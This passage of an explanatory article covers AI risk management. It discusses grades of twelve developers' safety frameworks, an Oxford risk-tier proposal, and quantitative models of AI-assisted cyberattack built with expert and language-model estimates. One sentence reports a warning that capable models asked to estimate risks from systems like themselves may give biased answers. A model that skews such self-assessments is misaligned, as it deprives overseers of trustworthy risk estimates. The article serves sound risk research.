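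The law's threshold is also much lower than OpenAI's. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but not as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework, though OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill that Congress has not passed, uses a definition similar to California's and would provide for licensed outside organisations to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate.

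### Twelve frameworks, graded

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can challenge any individual score.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

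| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance just by copying one another. For example, only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help much less with analysis and evaluation, the step in which a company scores its risks, because even the companies' best answers combined would score only 39%.

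Nearly all the frameworks share three weaknesses. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, since they concentrate on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Their safeguards against loss of control are mostly plans for research. Every company scored below 25% on stating its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

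The lack of a stated risk tolerance undermines the rest of a framework. Stelling and colleagues want each company to link a sign of danger to a required level of protection. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a cyberattack test, its safeguards must block a certain share of attacks. Without a stated tolerance, the company has no basis for setting that share at 99% rather than 90%.

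The researchers graded what companies had promised in writing in 2025, so a careless company with a long document might outscore a careful one with a short document. They mainly checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and some scores were a matter of judgement. The graders worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and three of them had helped to write the standard they applied. A different standard might have changed the companies' ranking, but it would be unlikely to reverse the finding on tolerance, because anyone can check whether a framework states a maximum acceptable probability.

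Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The Frontier Model Forum says its members are working on better threat models and ways to validate safeguards, and that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit need public discussion. That is a fair reason not to let companies decide alone which trade-offs are acceptable, but they already do so each time they release a model. If they published the number they used, the public could discuss it.

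### Oxford's proposal to bring likelihood back

Caputo and colleagues propose an alternative that came out of a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Developers would sort AI systems by expected harm into risk tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Each tier would have its own required safeguards. If no safeguard could bring a system down to an acceptable tier, the developer should not deploy it.

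In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. This is a risk matrix again, though with measured quantities on the axes, which avoids some of the usual faults. The developer would use the best method available for each danger:

- **Numbers**, where it can estimate likelihood and severity. Cyberattacks are a good candidate because organisations already report them, and small attacks will probably give some warning before large ones.
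- **Scenarios**, where it can't. The top tier would be a scenario that has fully come true, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it.
- **Capabilities**, where even scenarios don't work.

Most developers now begin with the method at the bottom of this list. The Oxford order is better in principle because it keeps developers focused for as long as possible on how much harm to expect. But the scenario tiers have a serious weakness for catastrophes. If a lower tier means that part of the harm has already happened, a developer may get its first warning too late, and a sudden disaster may not cause partial harm first.

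Developers would classify each system repeatedly, from before training until after release. A company can test its model but may know little about how many terrorist groups are looking for such a tool or what skills they have. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes supply that information. They also want developers to weigh the benefits of a release, once there is a reliable way to measure them.

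Shared tiers would also let people add up the risk from different companies. Suppose five developers each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the public faces an almost 5% chance of catastrophe each year and an almost 40% chance over ten years. Each developer could truthfully report that it had stayed within its limit, even though no one had asked the public whether the combined risk was acceptable.

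## Replacing matrix cells with probabilities: models of AI-assisted cyberattack

The Oxford proposal recommends that developers use numbers wherever they can, and suggests cyberattacks as a good candidate. In December 2025 SaferAI, the non-profit whose staff graded the developers' frameworks, published numerical models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack.

A matrix holds one likelihood and one severity for each scenario. A quantitative risk model splits the scenario into factors, gives each factor a range of possible values, and combines them into a range of expected loss. Analysts can run the model once for attackers without AI and again for attackers with it, and the difference estimates how much risk AI adds.

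### Three factors, with and without AI

Suppose the electricity distributor's staff build a small model of the heatwave attack. They think attackers who don't use AI make about 20 serious attempts a year, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success would cost the region $500 million. This gives the same 2% yearly chance as before, and an expected loss of 20 × 0.1% × $500 million, or $10 million a year. The table adds their low and high values, and a second set of guesses for attackers who use AI.

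| Factor | Without AI: low, middle, high | With AI: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 40, 160 |
| Chance of success | 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.05%, 0.15%, 0.45% |
| Loss per success | $250m, $500m, $1,000m | $300m, $600m, $1,200m |
| Expected loss per year | $1.25m, $10m, $80m | $1.5m, $36m, $864m |

In the middle estimates, AI doubles the number of attempts, raises the chance of success by half and increases the damage by a fifth. Together, these moderate changes multiply the expected loss by 3.6. The uncertainties in the three factors also multiply. Without AI, each factor's high value is four times its low value, so the highest expected loss is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times the lowest, compared with 576 times with AI.

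All three factors are unlikely to be at their highest at once, if they are independent. Analysts allow for this with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. As *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) explains, the results give the chance of exceeding any chosen limit. Here is what the distributor would get if each range covered 90% of the possibilities and values near the middle were the most likely. (The calculation uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

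| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 90% of estimates of expected yearly loss | $3m to $33m | $5m to $240m |
| Average | $13m | $70m |
| Chance that the expected loss is over $100m a year | Under 0.1% | 19% |

The averages are higher than the middle estimates of $10 million and $36 million because a few very large results pull them up. A wider range therefore raises the average even if the middle estimate stays the same.

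An AI model that helps attackers make more attempts will probably also help them succeed, so the factors are unlikely to be independent. If they rise and fall together, the range widens again towards the extremes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that most current models assume independence, though this is rarely justified. Checking the assumption pair by pair is laborious, because the number of pairs grows from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

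### How SaferAI chose and built its models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios.

The researchers built the scenarios by combining types of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest state agencies, with types of target and broad kinds of attack. They favoured attacks that had been common, removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The nine remaining scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state spying on a weapons manufacturer. In one, which is close to the heatwave attack, a state-backed team cuts off power from a regional electricity company with about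 500,000 customers.

The researchers left out attacks where they expected AI to be of little use, so the nine models can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. An attempt succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so the overall chance of success can be low even when each step is fairly easy. For example, an attempt with ten steps that each work 76% of the time succeeds only 6.4% of the time.

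The researchers published one model in full. It covers ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand payment, and their attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The estimate without AI is:

10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransoms in this model to the whole ransomware industry and got about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that one tracking company recorded for 2024. That is reassuringly close, but the scaling used several rough estimates, and the underlying data are poor. For example, the researchers' average ransom, based on one security company's survey, was about four times another company's figure.

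### From a test score to a number of attacks

The researchers then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure how capable the attackers' AI is. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them.

For each factor, such as the number of gangs, an expert estimates what the value would be if an AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Once the experts have done this for several levels of difficulty, anyone can enter a new AI model's score and get a new range of losses without consulting the experts again.

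The link between a benchmark score and a real attack is the weakest part of the method. Neither benchmark tests persuasion or negotiation, but the researchers used Cybench to estimate how often victims pay a ransom because it includes some encryption tasks. They admit that the fit is not ideal.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part in a two-round Delphi study of the ransomware scenario. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, each with a best guess, a low value, a high value and a confidence level. The experts differed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100%. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, and the researchers suspect the expert overlooked the baseline.

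For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated AI's effect by playing five invented cybersecurity experts. The researchers also had it estimate the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with those of human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its other figures were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total added risk could be more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes predicted less danger from a more capable AI, even though the prompt stated that the more capable AI could solve all the easier tasks.

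A human specialist checked the language model's estimates for implausible values. Even so, eight of the nine results depend on those estimates, and in the only direct comparison, the model's totals were much lower than people's.

### What the models produced

AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. These are the language model's results for the ransomware scenario:

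| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9m | $103m | $1.7bn |
| AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The second row is probably the better guide by now, since OpenAI has rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, so on a matrix with tenfold bands this one scenario would span four of them. The most likely loss, $103 million, isn't comparable with the $102 million estimate without AI, because the first is the peak of a simulated range and the second comes from multiplying single best guesses. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues instead compare averages from simulations.

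In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers had AI. The rationale generated by the language model was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its estimates also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. That lowers the average even if the underlying risk is unchanged, so some of the apparent fall in risk comes from the calculation.

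No single factor drove the increase in all the scenarios. A defence that only limited the number of attacks, for example, would miss much of the added danger.

The models also assume that attackers get past all of an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while the language model's caution may lower them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, though they think the comparisons can help set priorities.

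### Wisakanto's broader, coarser method

SaferAI studied a few scenarios in depth. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to cover many more in less detail. Probabilistic risk assessment is an established method in spaceflight and nuclear power, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in disaster and estimate the chance of each. A nuclear engineer can often look up how frequently a pump fails, but nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

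Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its *affordances* (the access and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life it could harm. They raise one of these to its highest plausible level, keep the rest fixed, and look for new dangers. The distributor's staff could increase the agent's access but not its skill. For instance, managers might also let it switch circuits on a neighbouring company's network during a storm. One mistake could then cut off customers of both companies, a scenario missing from the portfolio.

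In Murray and colleagues' method, assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If these are 80%, 10% and 20%, the result is 1.6%. Assessors then combine the resulting likelihood band with a severity band in a ten-level risk matrix, and a workbook collects the results in a report card.

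So a matrix still produces the rating, but its likelihood bands have defined odds, and assessors have to write down the assumptions behind each estimate. A director who doubts the 10% can challenge it directly. As with any matrix, though, small improvements may not change the rating. The formula also assumes that somebody misuses the system, so the distributor would need a different formula for the lost-skills blackout, which involves no misuse.

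### What 22 experts concluded

Jackson and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They see Wisakanto's framework as groundwork for other methods, and compare SaferAI's approach with one Jackson proposed with other colleagues earlier that year.

Jackson uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. SaferAI also uses these networks, but mainly to model the chain of steps in one attack. Jackson's network is meant to represent the wider system, including defences, and to estimate whether a threat has crossed a threshold that requires action, such as pausing a deployment. The tables grow quickly as causes are added, and an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard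 network also can't contain loops, so it is poor at showing how attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.

The paper does not name a best method, and because leading developers of all three methods co-wrote it, it isn't an independent test. The workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models, partly because organisations use them for different purposes. A company comparing safeguards needs to see the steps in an attack, while a regulator enforcing a limit needs a clear and cautious answer close to that limit. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank the same safeguard above another, which is enough for a company deciding which to buy first.

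Participants also warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk because they cover few scenarios. A lower bound can justify buying a safeguard but not concluding that a system is safe.

### Precision, proof and harms without steps

The most common complaint about such models is false precision. Adding detail can make this worse because every extra step needs another guess, and many workshop participants doubted that the available data justify complex models. But a vague rating such as "unlikely" rests on the same guesses without showing them, so publishing the full range of estimates is a better response than returning to verbal ratings.

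Analysts can also check which guesses add most to the uncertainty in the result. In the distributor's model with AI, the number of attempts accounts for about half of the uncertainty and the loss per success for only about an eighth. Better information about how often attackers try would therefore narrow the range much more than a better estimate of the damage.

A more serious problem is that these models, like the underwriters' estimates, cannot be checked against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US nuclear regulator also relies on expert judgement. Nuclear experts, however, can draw on decades of data about components.

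Researchers can test parts of a model. Some trials already measure how much better novice hackers perform with AI, and analysts can compare the results with the model's estimate for the same step. Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones such as a "significant" increase. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from phishing and losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong. Checking predictions against recorded losses works only for frequent events such as common crimes.

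Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing risks from the most capable AI into three kinds: experts have not reached agreement, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to apply what experts already agree on. They find that organisations and researchers have made only limited use of established risk methods for these systems. The lack of proof that a model can be trusted is mainly a problem of the first kind. Better training would not solve it, because the workshop participants could not agree on what evidence would be enough. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

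Language models could make estimates much cheaper, but they would be estimating the danger from systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise that they are being asked to do this and give biased answers. A company that uses models for these estimates should also have people estimate at least some of the same factors, as SaferAI did.

Some harms do not fit this kind of model. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, where it is hard to say what would count as an "attempt" and the effects build on one another for years. Applying the formula to these harms would produce guesses that look more rigorous than they are.

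### When to pay for a model

A full model takes experts weeks or months, so it is worth building only if the result could change a decision. Suppose the distributor could build a separate control network that costs $12 million a year and halves the chance of a successful attack. The network pays for itself if the expected loss without it is above $24 million a year. In the worked example, the chance that the loss is that high is about 12% without AI and 64% with it, so the board has good reason to find out how much AI helps attackers. If a $200,000 filter on fault reports also halved the chance of a successful attack, it would be worth buying even at the bottom of both ranges, and the board wouldn't need a model.

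The heatwave attack is the distributor's best candidate for a full model. It can be divided into steps, some data exist on similar attacks, and the strongest safeguards are expensive. The staff should run the model a second time with deaths in place of dollars, because SaferAI's models measure only economic damage. At 80 deaths per successful attack, the middle estimates give 1.6 expected deaths a year without AI and 4.8 with it.

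A matrix and the company's own work records are enough for the live-line accident, because a physical lock is a sensible precaution whether the chance of the accident is 20% or 40%. A matrix is also enough for sorting dozens of minor risks.

The Australian grid ranked the lost-skills blackout last, so the scenario needs more than a matrix cell, but a large model would add little. The staff have already split the scenario into three steps. The least certain estimate is the 10% chance of a faulty update that disables every agent, and simulation won't improve that guess. The money would be better spent on a drill with the agent switched off.

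A full model is most justified when a company is about to release a powerful AI system to millions of people, because outsiders would bear most of the loss. Someone independent should then check the work. Workshop participants thought that an organisation should not both audit a developer and sell it services.

A finished model, like a published disaster narrative, could help attackers, because its probabilities show which defences are weakest. The distributor can give its whole board the range of losses and the main assumptions, and share the figures for each step only with the few people who need them.
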